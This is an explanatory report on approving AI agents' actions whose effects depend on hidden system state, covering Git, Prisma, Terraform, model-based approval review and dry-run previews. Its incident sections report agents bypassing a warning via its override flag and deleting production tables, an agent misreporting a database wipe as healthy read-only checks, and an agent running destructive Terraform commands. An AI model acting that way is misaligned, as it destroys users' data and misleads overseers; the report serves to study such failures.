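# Approving agent actions whose effects depend on system state

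## Agent actions, system state and approval requests

An AI agent is a model that acts on a computer system by calling tools or running commands. It may edit files, change a setting, install a program or update a database. Before some of these actions, many agents pause and send an approval request, a message that shows the proposed action. The agent runs the action only if a person or, increasingly, a second model approves it. The action's effect depends on both its wording and the system state, which is everything about the running system that influences what an action does, including data, settings, links, load, permissions and dependencies.

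The command `git reset --hard` is an everyday example of an action whose effects depend on system state. Git is a program that records the history of a body of code. A developer edits files in a working folder and saves snapshots of them, called commits. The index holds what the next commit will contain. Without further arguments, `git reset --hard` makes the index and the working folder match the latest commit. According to the *Reset Demystified* chapter of the official Git book, it replaces everything "across the board without checking".

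Suppose an agent proposes `git reset --hard` on Monday and again on Thursday. The approval request reads the same both times, but the effects differ. On Monday the developer has just committed all her work, so the folder already matches the latest commit and the command changes nothing. On Thursday she has been writing since morning without committing. The command overwrites her files with Wednesday's versions, and Git can't recover her edits. A programmer warned in The Universe of Discourse's *git-reset* (2010) that the command, at the wrong time, can "utterly destroy a day's work". If she had committed the work, she could still have recovered it, because Git's log of earlier commits reaches back 30 days by default, according to adamj.eu's blog post *Git* (2024).

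Git's reference manual for `git reset` has tables that list outcomes by the state of the files. If a file is at version A in the working folder, B in the index and C in the latest commit, a hard reset to that commit leaves C in all three places, and A is lost. If the file was already at C everywhere, the same reset changes nothing. The `--keep` option preserves uncommitted edits and aborts if the reset would conflict with them, so the command itself checks the state, whereas with `--hard` the approver has to do so.

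A user of the code editor Cursor reported a case of this on the product's forum, in a post titled *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*. Several agents working in parallel in one folder had overwritten each other's edits. The recovery attempt reportedly used `git reset --hard` or a similar clean-up command, and it wiped out earlier uncommitted work as well as project files that had never been committed. This is one user's account, but the mechanism is the same one the manual describes.

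### From tool call to approval request

A language model produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The parameters are values that specify what the tool should work on. The program around the model runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) defines coding agents as tools that use large language models and can call external tools to carry out software development tasks. In a post about its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI (2026) lists the typical tasks as reviewing code repositories, running commands and working with development tools, all of which people previously had to do themselves.

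OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, contains a compact example of an action that needs approval. A customer-support agent has a tool named `cancel_order` with a single parameter, `order_id`, and the developer has marked the tool as needing approval. When a user asks the agent to cancel order 123, the proposed action comes down to this:

```
cancel_order(order_id=123)
```

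The program then records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending request with a saved copy of the paused run. The developer's application approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes from the saved copy, either immediately or much later. The guide calls this copy "state", which is a narrower use of the word than in this report, because the copy preserves the agent's side of the work but not the shop's order database.

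The sample program in the guide displays even less than the line above. It prints "Approval required" and the name of the tool, but not the order number. Developers can show more, and most would, but an approver who sees only the number can't know whether order 123 is still unpaid or left the warehouse yesterday. Cancelling an unpaid order is trivial, but cancelling one that has shipped leads to a return, a refund and perhaps a dispute with the courier.

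Products differ in which actions they ask users to approve. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running a command or modifying a file, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings that Codex combines. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. Codex therefore asks mostly when an action would go beyond the sandbox. It does not ask about actions that the sandbox and the policy already allow. OpenAI's examples of what prompts a request include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites.

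Another approach sorts actions by whether they can be undone. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype in which developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible, so the program requests the user's approval. Scrolling a page is labelled never irreversible, so the program proceeds. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe irreversible", and a second model judges whether the user needs to see it. This middle label is needed because a click can open a menu or place an order, depending on the page.

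### Effect as a function of action and state

The Git example has a general form:

effect = F(action, state)

The action is the tool or command shown in the request, with its parameters. The state is the system's state when the action runs. The effect is the difference the action makes to the system and to those who depend on it. F represents how the system responds, given the action and the state as inputs. It covers the tool's own code, the operating system, the database and any other program that reacts to the change. An approval request usually shows the action but not the state.

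A reviewer who reads only the request is judging a range of possible effects. If *a* is the proposed action and *S* is the set of states the reviewer cannot rule out, the possible effects are the values F(*a*, *s*) for all *s* in *S*. The text of the request is enough to decide on if these effects are all nearly alike, but if they range from "no change" to "a day's work lost", approving the request means guessing which state the system is in.

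The width of the range depends on the reviewer as much as on the command. A developer who committed her work a minute ago knows that a hard reset is harmless, so for her *S* contains only the safe cases. A colleague supervising several agents at once may not know whether the reset is safe. Either of them can find out by running `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, and Anthropic now gives that output to its automated reviewer before such commands.

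The relevant state may also be on another machine. The command `git push` copies commits to a repository elsewhere, often on a company's server or a hosting service. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the same push can be routine or a leak depending on its destination, because code that belongs in a private repository should not end up in a public one. Whether the destination is public is set on the remote machine, and the command may not show it.

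By contrast, the amount and payee almost completely determine the effect of a bank transfer. If a customer approves a payment of 200 euros to a named account, one balance falls by 200 euros and another rises by 200. System state still matters if the sender lacks the money or the receiving account has closed, but the bank normally refuses or returns the payment in those cases. A confirmation screen showing the amount and payee is therefore a reasonable basis for approval.

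An agent's approval requests look much the same, each with a name and a few values, but the actions behind them often differ in kind. The effect of a configuration change, such as cutting a time limit from thirty seconds to five, depends on which programs read the setting and how slowly they are responding at that moment. The effect of a code deployment, which puts a new version of a program into service, depends on the data, settings and other programs in place when the new version starts. The effect of a migration, which changes the structure or location of stored data, depends on how much data there is, what it contains and which programs are using it during the migration.

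Developers also cannot count on catching a bad action later, when they review the code the agent has written. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and that reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code. In their survey, 61% of the developers who said they checked all or most of their agents' code with care still often let some kind of action through without examining the request closely.

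### Basic vocabulary

Engineers worked with changes whose effects depend on system state long before agents did, and most of the terms come from engineering. One example is a migration that deletes the phone number column from an online shop's customer table.

- The table is in production, the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to test copies.
- A dry run computes what the action would do without doing it, and might show that the column holds 40,000 numbers.
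- A diff is a list of differences between the present state and the proposed one, here a table with one column fewer.
- The blast radius is the set of components, data and people that the action would affect or could damage, which in this case includes the delivery software that reads the numbers and the drivers who ring customers from the doorstep.
- A rollback returns the system to an earlier version or state after a change. It could restore the column, though an empty one unless somebody had kept a copy of the data.

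Dry runs and diffs show the reviewer some of what F would return before the decision. A rollback helps only afterwards, and the phone numbers show why it may help less than its name suggests.

### How common agents and approval prompts are

By mid-2026, most professional developers used coding agents at work. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, weighted to represent developers worldwide. Between May and July, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) is based on a poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and 37% used them daily, up from 14%. The two surveys are hard to compare directly because the Stack Overflow poll was earlier and much smaller, and its respondents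 included executives, academic researchers and students.

Use on live systems is less common. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Developers who work with AI mostly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%), while 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Our World in Data cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Even so, 20% is a substantial minority for the work where system state matters most.

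In Stack Overflow's April poll, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. This control can require users to answer many prompts. Anthropic writes that developers who answer permission prompts make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and reports that users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code. Its engineers use the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in attention as a person answers many such requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off.

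In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began using models to review approval requests. In April OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies requests at the sandbox boundary. Until then, users had to choose between a default mode with frequent human approval and a full-access mode with little oversight (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Claude Code has a similar automated check called auto mode, which developers were already using that spring. In August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A model does not tire of reviewing requests, but if it sees only the command, it lacks information about the system's state, just as a person would. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

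## Why the listed parameters do not determine the effect

A reviewer who sees a command and its parameters may still not know which object a name in the request refers to, what lies behind that object, who else depends on it, or what else the system is doing when the action runs. There is a documented failure involving each of these gaps. These cases are evidence about systems more than about reviewers, and in at least one the agent ran its commands without asking anyone.

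### What a name points to

Many parameters are names, and the system looks up what they refer to only when the action runs. A program that uses a database, for example, usually reads the database's address from a setting, which developers often keep in a file named `.env`. A command that works on "the database" works on whichever one that file names at the time, whether it is a practice copy on a laptop or production. Prisma, a tool that many programs use to define and change database tables, had for years a reset command that needs no address at all:

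```
prisma migrate reset --force
```

The command wipes the database completely. On a practice copy that is the point, because the developer wants to start again from scratch.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes an agent that deleted 87 production tables because the `.env` file pointed at the production database. Somebody had asked the agent to change one field in the schema, which defines a database's tables and columns. A warning blocked the change. The error text that database tools print in such cases includes the flag that overrides the warning, and the agent did what the text suggested. The tool did not check which database the `.env` file specified. Madden, who writes for Prisma and was introducing a new version of it, blames such losses on the tools rather than the agents.

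The loss of a Supabase database in the same summer is a separate event, and Madden also treats the two as different cases. Supabase hosts databases for other people's applications. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) dates the loss to 28 July and puts it at 22 tables. According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a developer had connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to a website's live database and let it run commands without confirmation. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. For this comparison, Prisma uses a shadow database, a disposable database that it wipes and rebuilds by replaying the migrations on file. The agent specified the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped it and began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables that were not in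 that set disappeared altogether. The site was a personal project, and its developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The same command had already emptied another company's production database. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, reconstructs the event from the agent's log. A leftover `.env` file in a temporary working folder supplied the production credentials. Seconds before running the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes", and afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy. The first user to log in, 72 seconds later, received a new account in an empty database.

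The cases differ in what a reviewer would have needed to know. For the 87 tables, it was one fact about the system, the address in the `.env` file. Wisp's logged command contained the variable `$PROD` twice, as the database to inspect and as the shadow database, so a reviewer familiar with shadow databases could have refused it on the text alone. But a reviewer who assumed that a command named "diff" only compares things would have had no reason to refuse it. That reviewer didn't know how the tool responds, which is part of F in the formula effect = F(action, state).

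### What lies behind the target

Even when the name points to the right object, an action may affect more than the name suggests. For example, a Windows junction looks like an ordinary folder but links to a folder elsewhere on the disk. If a program deletes the files it finds in the junction, they are deleted from that other folder.

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files of a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project as software for analysing historical stock-options data. The fullest account is Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026).

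The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions leading back into the live project. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, but left the junctions in place. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 (87%) were live files.

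The target folder was the right one, and deleting its contents was a reasonable step in the task. The deletion caused damage because the folder contained junctions and the script followed them instead of removing only the links. A request showing the folder's path would have included neither fact. A quick look in a file browser might not have helped either, since junctions look like folders there.

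The size of the loss also depended on whether the developer had an up-to-date copy of the project on another machine. There was no such copy, and the script reached the `.git` folder too, which holds the project's local history. With a current copy, the developer could have restored the files in about an hour. No one has independently confirmed how much was lost, but the mechanism follows from how junctions work.

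### Who else depends on the target

An action can also do exactly what its author intended to the right object and still cause damage, because another program relied on the object's previous state. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for many sites, had a failure of this kind on 18 November 2025, though no AI agent was involved. The failure happened in four steps, which Cloudflare described in a detailed post-mortem published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

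1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to the permissions of a database system. Users already had implicit access to a set of underlying tables. The change made that access explicit, so that users could also see descriptions of these tables, such as the names of their columns.
2. Another program regularly asked the database for the columns of one table, in order to build a configuration file for Cloudflare's bot detection. Its query gave the name of the table but not the name of the database. It now received the columns of the underlying tables as well, and the number of rows more than doubled.
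3. The system distributed the enlarged file to all the machines in the network. The bot detection software there reserved memory for at most 200 entries, well above the usual 60 or so, and the new file exceeded the limit.
4. The software that handles web traffic crashed when it loaded the file, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. The first errors in customer traffic appeared at 11:28.

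Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of this traffic software to a newer one, and the file affected the two versions differently. The newer version returned errors. The older one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real people.

The state of the database also made the cause hard to find. Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, and a query rebuilt the configuration file every five minutes. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, and a good file otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack at first. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

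Anyone reviewing the permission change in advance would have seen the correct users gaining access to the correct tables. The change also had a security purpose, which was to allow finer control over what each user's queries could do. The harm came from a query that didn't filter by database, a limit of 200, and the way the traffic software handled an error, none of which were part of the permissions. With the database filter in place, the same change would have caused no harm. Maps of which components depend on which can help a reviewer find such connections, though some errors in these maps are unavoidable.

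### Load and work in progress

The last kind of missing information is what else is happening on the system. Load (the amount of work the system is handling) and concurrency (several operations running at once) can both make a harmless action harmful, even if the data, settings and links stay the same.

Cloudflare's recovery is a small example. During the outage, many customers could not log in to the dashboard, where they manage their settings. After engineers restored the correct file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the dashboard, reducing its availability again from 14:40 until 15:30. Restoring the file was the right action, but on an ordinary day there would have been no backlog of users waiting to log in.

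This problem usually arises in databases, where changing a table may require locking it while other queries wait. The lock is harmless when traffic is low but can halt a busy service.

Work in progress matters most when an agent repeats an action. If an agent sends an order and receives no answer, a second attempt creates a duplicate if the first one went through, and the only order if it didn't. The approval request for the second attempt would look just like the request for the first. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by Li that tested leading models in episodes where the outcome of a first attempt was still pending or the system had received the request twice. The agents repeated the write in 56% to 74% of these episodes.

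### Two states, one request

Suppose a system can be in either of two states that produce the same approval request, and the request should be approved in state A but denied in state B. A rule based only on the request must give the same answer in both states, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Answering at random does not avoid the problem. A reviewer who says yes with probability *p* is wrong in state A with probability 1 − *p* and wrong in state B with probability *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so in one of the states the reviewer is wrong at least half the time. A more careful person or a more capable model would do no better without information that distinguishes the two states.

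The argument does not apply when the reviewer can already rule out one of the states, as the developer can if she has committed her work before a hard reset. It also does not establish how often each state occurs, and a rule that is wrong only in a very rare state might still be good enough, depending on the stakes.

Suppose resetting a practice database saves the developer work worth 50 units, but running the same command on production loses 100,000 units. The request does not show the target, and from experience the chance that it is production is 2%. Let *c* be the effort of looking up the target before answering, measured in the same units.

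| Decision | Practice database (98%) | Production (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve without looking | 50 | −100,000 | −1,951 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look up the target, then decide | 50 − *c* | −*c* | 49 − *c* |

On average, approving blindly gains 0.98 × 50 = 49 from the good cases and loses 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 from the bad ones. Refusing avoids the loss but also gives up the useful resets. If the developer checks the target first and approves only when it is the practice database, she keeps the 49 minus the effort of checking. Reading one line of a settings file takes effort worth far less than 49 on this scale.

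Approving blindly is better than refusing only if the chance of hitting production is below 50 in 100,050, or about 1 in 2,000. Even below that threshold, a lookup can be worthwhile. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, blind approval has an expected value of about 40 and approval after a lookup has an expected value of about 50 minus *c*, so the lookup is better if *c* is less than 10.

However, the lookup has to be accurate. If it mistakes production for the practice database 2% of the time when the target is production, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 40, which leaves only 9 minus *c*. With a 5% error rate, refusing would be better. Wisp's agent, which mistook its own command for a read-only check, shows how such an error can arise.

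Reviewers do not reliably learn from experience to check the system state. If each approval made without checking has a 2% chance of going wrong, about 36% of reviewers who never check (0.98 to the power of 50) would see no failures in their first fifty approvals. Their policy would look safe to them even if it does more harm than good on average.

### Why more fields do not settle the matter

One remedy is to add the missing facts to the request. A line identifying the target as production would probably have stopped the deletion of the 87 tables, and such a line is easy to produce. But someone has to choose the fields in advance. The Windows deletion would have needed a field for files reachable through links, and Cloudflare's permission change would have needed one for the number of rows returned to a program that the change did not mention. Two results from computer science explain why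 no list of fields covers every case.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published Rice's theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as deleting a live file, rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a given program ever finishes, a question known as the halting problem. It follows that no checker can determine for every script whether it will delete a file. For any program *P*, one can write a script that first runs *P* in isolation, where it cannot touch the live files, and then deletes one of them. The script deletes the file if and only if *P* finishes, so a checker that could always predict the deletion would solve the halting problem.

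The theorem matters for agents because coding agents do much of their work through tools that accept arbitrary code, such as shell commands or scripts, as a parameter. The `cancel_order` tool runs fixed code that engineers can study in advance, but the clean-up script that went through the junctions was code the agent wrote for that task. No procedure can always correctly fill in a field labelled "files this script will delete" for arbitrary scripts, even with complete knowledge of the system state.

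Some commands are still predictable. A checker can be right about many programs and return "unknown" for the rest, and engineers can restrict the language until the question becomes answerable. A real computer's behaviour is also decidable in principle because its memory is finite, but it has too many possible states for this to be useful in practice. Running the script on a copy of the system shows its effect, but only for the state that was copied.

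The second result comes from early work on machine planning. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described STRIPS, a program that represented each action by the conditions it requires and its effects. Listing an action's direct effects is manageable, but accounting for all the indirect ones is difficult, and this became known as the ramification problem. If a robot carries a suitcase into another room, everything in the suitcase moves too, and whoever lists the effects of "carry" cannot know what a future suitcase will contain.

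Researchers can replace the list with a general rule, such as that things inside a container move with it, and let the program derive the consequences. This works only to the extent that somebody has written down the rules. To derive Cloudflare's error pages from the permission change, a program would have needed the facts that a certain query lacked a filter, that each row it returned became an entry in a file, that the file had a limit, and that the traffic software crashed when a file exceeded it. Each of these facts was somewhere in Cloudflare's code, but nobody had brought them together as consequences of changing a permission.

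### Declaring effects tool by tool

Tool makers have a good reply to both results. If agents use a fixed set of tools, and people who know each tool declare its effects, nobody has to predict what arbitrary code will do. The reviewer, or a program acting for the reviewer, can rely on the declarations instead.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has included such declarations since March 2025. They consist mainly of four yes-or-no labels. Any labels a tool's maker leaves out default to the riskier answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

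| Label | What it declares | Assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

A program can use these labels to skip the approval request for a read-only tool and require one for a destructive tool. But a dishonest or careless maker can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, therefore describes all the labels as hints and warns against basing decisions on those from untrusted sources. In March 2026, many makers left the labels out, and no program that connected to the tools displayed the labels in its approval prompts.

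Kovalenko and Redchych tested what happens when every label is present and correct. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which each tool has one of four declared effects. A pure tool only computes from its parameters, a read tool reads the state, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo. The last category depends on consequences, so it includes sending an email, which the recipients may already have read. Each tool also declares a footprint, the set of resources it reads and writes. For example, the footprint of a tool that moves a calendar event is the event whose number appears in the parameters.

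With these declarations, a program can replay an agent's calls and find every destructive call that the user had not confirmed, without a person or a second model as judge. In 498 office tasks, the small open model Qwen3-4B made 94 such calls. After training on correct examples, it made none and completed 99% of the tasks, up from 53%.

The improvement did not carry over to the shop, whose 17 tools were absent from the training. There the original model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks, while the first two trained versions did so 37 and 24 times. Neither version had been given the declared effects, and Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the training had tied asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools. They then wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and varied the tool names in part of the training data. Unconfirmed actions fell from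 24 to 19, still well above the original model's 7. Correct labels are therefore of limited use if the model itself has to act on them. An outside program that requires confirmation for every destructive tool would not depend on what the model has learned.

Someone still has to write the declarations. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer them for 100 invented tools. Each declaration, which they call a contract, lists what a tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. They scored the lists with F1, which combines completeness and correctness and equals 1 for a perfect match. Working from documentation, the models averaged 1.00 for requirements but only 0.77 for effects. The models' risk labels, chosen from a short scale such as low, medium and high, were correct 63% to 67% of the time when inferred from names, descriptions or documentation.

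Records of actual runs, which contain the state before and after each call, helped considerably. With both documentation and these records, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.98 for effects. A filter then used these contracts to offer an agent only the tool it needed next. Across four models, agents completed 98% of 102 multi-step tasks with the learned contracts, 99% with handwritten contracts, and 78% when offered all 100 tools.

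This is strong evidence that contracts help agents choose the right tool, but much weaker evidence that they predict damage. Babu and Iyer used mocked tools, which return prepared answers and have no irreversible effects. The records came mainly from successful runs, so a side effect that occurs only in a rare state would seldom appear in the records. Babu and Iyer also note that risk depends on context, including the user's intent and permissions, and recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools.

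A tool's label stays the same in every system state, even when the tool's effect changes. For example, `prisma migrate diff` is effectively read-only when the shadow database is disposable, but it destroys everything in the production database when that is used as the shadow database. Labeling the command read-only would be wrong in the destructive case, while labeling it destructive would trigger a warning for every routine comparison and add to approval fatigue.

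Footprints are more precise because they use the parameters, but they rely on each name referring to one known resource. For a tool that deletes a folder, the natural footprint is "everything under this path", and 614 junctions would have made that footprint badly incomplete. Cloudflare's permission change would also have had an accurate label, such as "a write that adds access and removes nothing". A fixed label also can't include the current load.

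A declaration can come closer to the actual effect if the tool checks it against the system at runtime. In the new version of Prisma that Madden introduces, every migration declares which version of the schema it starts from and will not run on a database with a different version. Madden includes a wrong `.env` file among the mistakes this will stop, but a production database with the same schema version as the practice copy would pass the check. Model Context Protocol reports that a working group on its labels is considering a similar step, in which software would evaluate some labels at runtime instead of reading a fixed value.

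## Dry runs and diff previews

A tool can supply some of the information missing from an approval request by reading the system's state and working out what the action would do. Such a preview would probably have stopped the script that followed Windows junctions into a live project. If the script had first listed the files it was about to delete, following junctions as the deletion did, it would have listed more than seven times as many files as the old mirror contained.

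Previews come from dry runs, and tools usually present the result as a diff. In the notation of effect = F(action, state), a preview is

preview = G(action, state as read)

A dry run covers only the steps that the tool can carry out without changing anything, and it relies on whatever the tool has read about the system. Its preview matches the action's real effect only if the skipped steps would make no difference and the tool has read the right state.

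### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform is a widely used program for managing cloud infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases and networks that companies rent from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engineers, or their agents, write configuration files that describe the infrastructure they want. Terraform then creates, changes or deletes servers, databases and networks, which it calls resources, to match the description. It also keeps a state file, which links each name in the configuration to a real resource. This file can be on the engineer's computer or in a remote location that several people share (Howard, *Terraform*, 2022). The file is only a record of the system's state, so it can be wrong or missing.

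According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, published by the company that makes Terraform, the program computes a preview, or plan, in three steps.

1. It reads the current settings of the existing resources and updates its record of them. Engineers call this step the refresh.
2. It compares the configuration with the updated record.
3. It lists the actions that would make the resources match the configuration.

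The refresh catches drift, a difference between a system's recorded state and its real state. For example, someone may have enlarged a server by hand during an outage. The option `-refresh=false` skips this step to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

However, the refresh covers only resources in the state file. If the configuration describes an existing database that is missing from the file, Terraform plans to create a second one.

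By default, `terraform apply` computes a new plan, prints it and waits for the user to type "yes" before carrying out the changes. An auto-approve option skips this confirmation. Engineers can save a plan and have Terraform execute it later, though the system may have changed in the meantime.

### Reading a plan line by line

Suppose somebody asks an agent to give an online shop's web server more memory and to encrypt the customer database. Both requests are sensible. The agent edits two lines of the configuration, and Terraform prints a plan, shortened here to the lines that matter:

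```
 1  # aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
 2  ~ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
 3      ~ instance_type = "t3.small" -> "t3.large"
 4    }
 5  # aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
 6  -/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
 7      ~ address           = "customers.c1a2.example" -> (known after apply)
 8      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
 9    }
10  Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
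```

Lines 1 to 4 describe an update in place, which Terraform marks with a tilde. The shop keeps the same server, and AWS gives it more memory. AWS has to stop and restart the server to do this, which the plan does not show. A shop with only one web server will be offline for a short time during the restart.

The danger is in lines 5 and 6, where `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the database and then create an empty replacement. Line 8 shows why. AWS cannot turn on encryption for an existing database of this type, so Terraform has to create a new one to match the configuration. The plan contains no warning about customer data, because Terraform manages the database as a resource and does not read the rows inside it. Replacing a web server is often routine, so the reviewer has to know that the same symbol is much more serious next to a database.

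The address on line 7 is not yet known, because AWS assigns it when creating the database. If the new address differs from the old one, any program with the old address in its settings will lose its connection.

In line 10, Terraform counts the replacement as one addition and one destruction. Nobody asked the agent to delete anything, so "1 to destroy" is the quickest way to spot the problem. A reviewer who notices it should reject the plan and ask the agent to make an encrypted copy of the database first, then switch the shop over to the copy.

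Unknown values can matter more than an address. In *Terraform Plan Data Source Refresh Output*, a user of HashiCorp's forum posted a real plan that included an access policy, which determines who may use a resource. Terraform would not read the policy until the apply, because the configuration referred to "values not yet known". A security reviewer would have wanted to see the policy's text before approving.

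### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he lost its production database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives a timeline, and he added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

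Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. The agent advised keeping the two separate, but he overruled it. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts.

At about 10 pm the agent ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. The plan proposed creating about a hundred resources, where Grigorev expected five or six. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, although he thought he kept it in shared storage. Without the file, Terraform's refresh had no resources to look up, so it planned to build everything from scratch, including the course platform that was already running. The agent started the apply while Grigorev was still taking in the number. By the time he stopped it, it had created some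 duplicate resources.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, using the AWS command-line tool, and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. Grigorev did not notice that this replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production resources.

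Some of the duplicates were hard to delete one by one, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`. It argued that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and did not stop the agent.

The command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource in the state file. It would have removed only duplicates before the agent unpacked the archive, but afterwards it removed the course platform's database, private network, load balancers and application cluster. Grigorev discovered the deletion when the website stopped loading. AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database.

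He upgraded his AWS support contract around midnight, which raised his bill by about 10%. AWS found a backup that was not visible in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

The plan before the first apply clearly showed that something was wrong, and Grigorev recognised this at once. But the agent had already moved on to the apply, so he saw the warning too late to prevent the duplicates. The plan listed a hundred creations but not the reason for them, and he learned that the state file was missing only after asking the agent.

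Nobody read a plan before Terraform destroyed the resources. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for a "yes", but Grigorev describes the command as auto-approved in his timeline. The list would have included the production database. He might still have missed it, because the duplicates came from the same configuration and so had the same names in Terraform. The length of the list would have been a better clue, because the interrupted apply had created only some of the resources and the agent had since deleted part of those.

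Even a careful reading of the plan would not have revealed the whole loss. Terraform did not manage the automatic backups as separate resources, so they would not have appeared in the plan's list. At most, a setting named `delete_automated_backups` would have appeared among the database's many properties. Grigorev had not known that AWS deletes these backups with the database. The plan would also have contained nothing about the students or their work.

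Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He now has the agent generate a plan, then reviews it and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, set up backups that Terraform does not control, and switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Deletion protection should make a mistaken `terraform destroy` fail even if nobody reads the plan.

### What other tools read and skip

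Other tools compute their previews differently, and the table shows what each one reads and leaves out.

| Preview | State it reads | Steps it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | The state file, refreshed from the live resources listed in it | All changes, and many of the cloud provider's own checks |
| Kubernetes, client-side dry run | Mainly the submitted file | The server's checks and everything after them |
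| Kubernetes, server-side dry run | The live cluster and its rules | Storing the object and acting on it |
| CloudFormation change set | The template from the last deployment | Reading live settings, and all changes |
| CloudFormation, drift-aware change set | That template and most live settings | All changes |
| Azure what-if | The live resources | All changes, and expressions that need a real deployment |
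| Ansible check mode | The machines themselves | All changes, and any task that does not support the mode |
| SQL in a transaction, then undone | The live database | Only the final commit |

Kubernetes runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster. Users tell a central server what to run by submitting descriptions called objects. A client-side dry run checks an object on the user's own computer. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) points out that a client-side dry run misses every check that exists only on the server.

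In a server-side dry run, the server processes the request almost as it would a real one, filling in missing values, applying the cluster's own rules and checking the result, but it doesn't store the object. `kubectl diff` then compares the result with the live object. This can reveal server changes that the submission's author didn't expect, such as a list being reordered when the server merges two versions.

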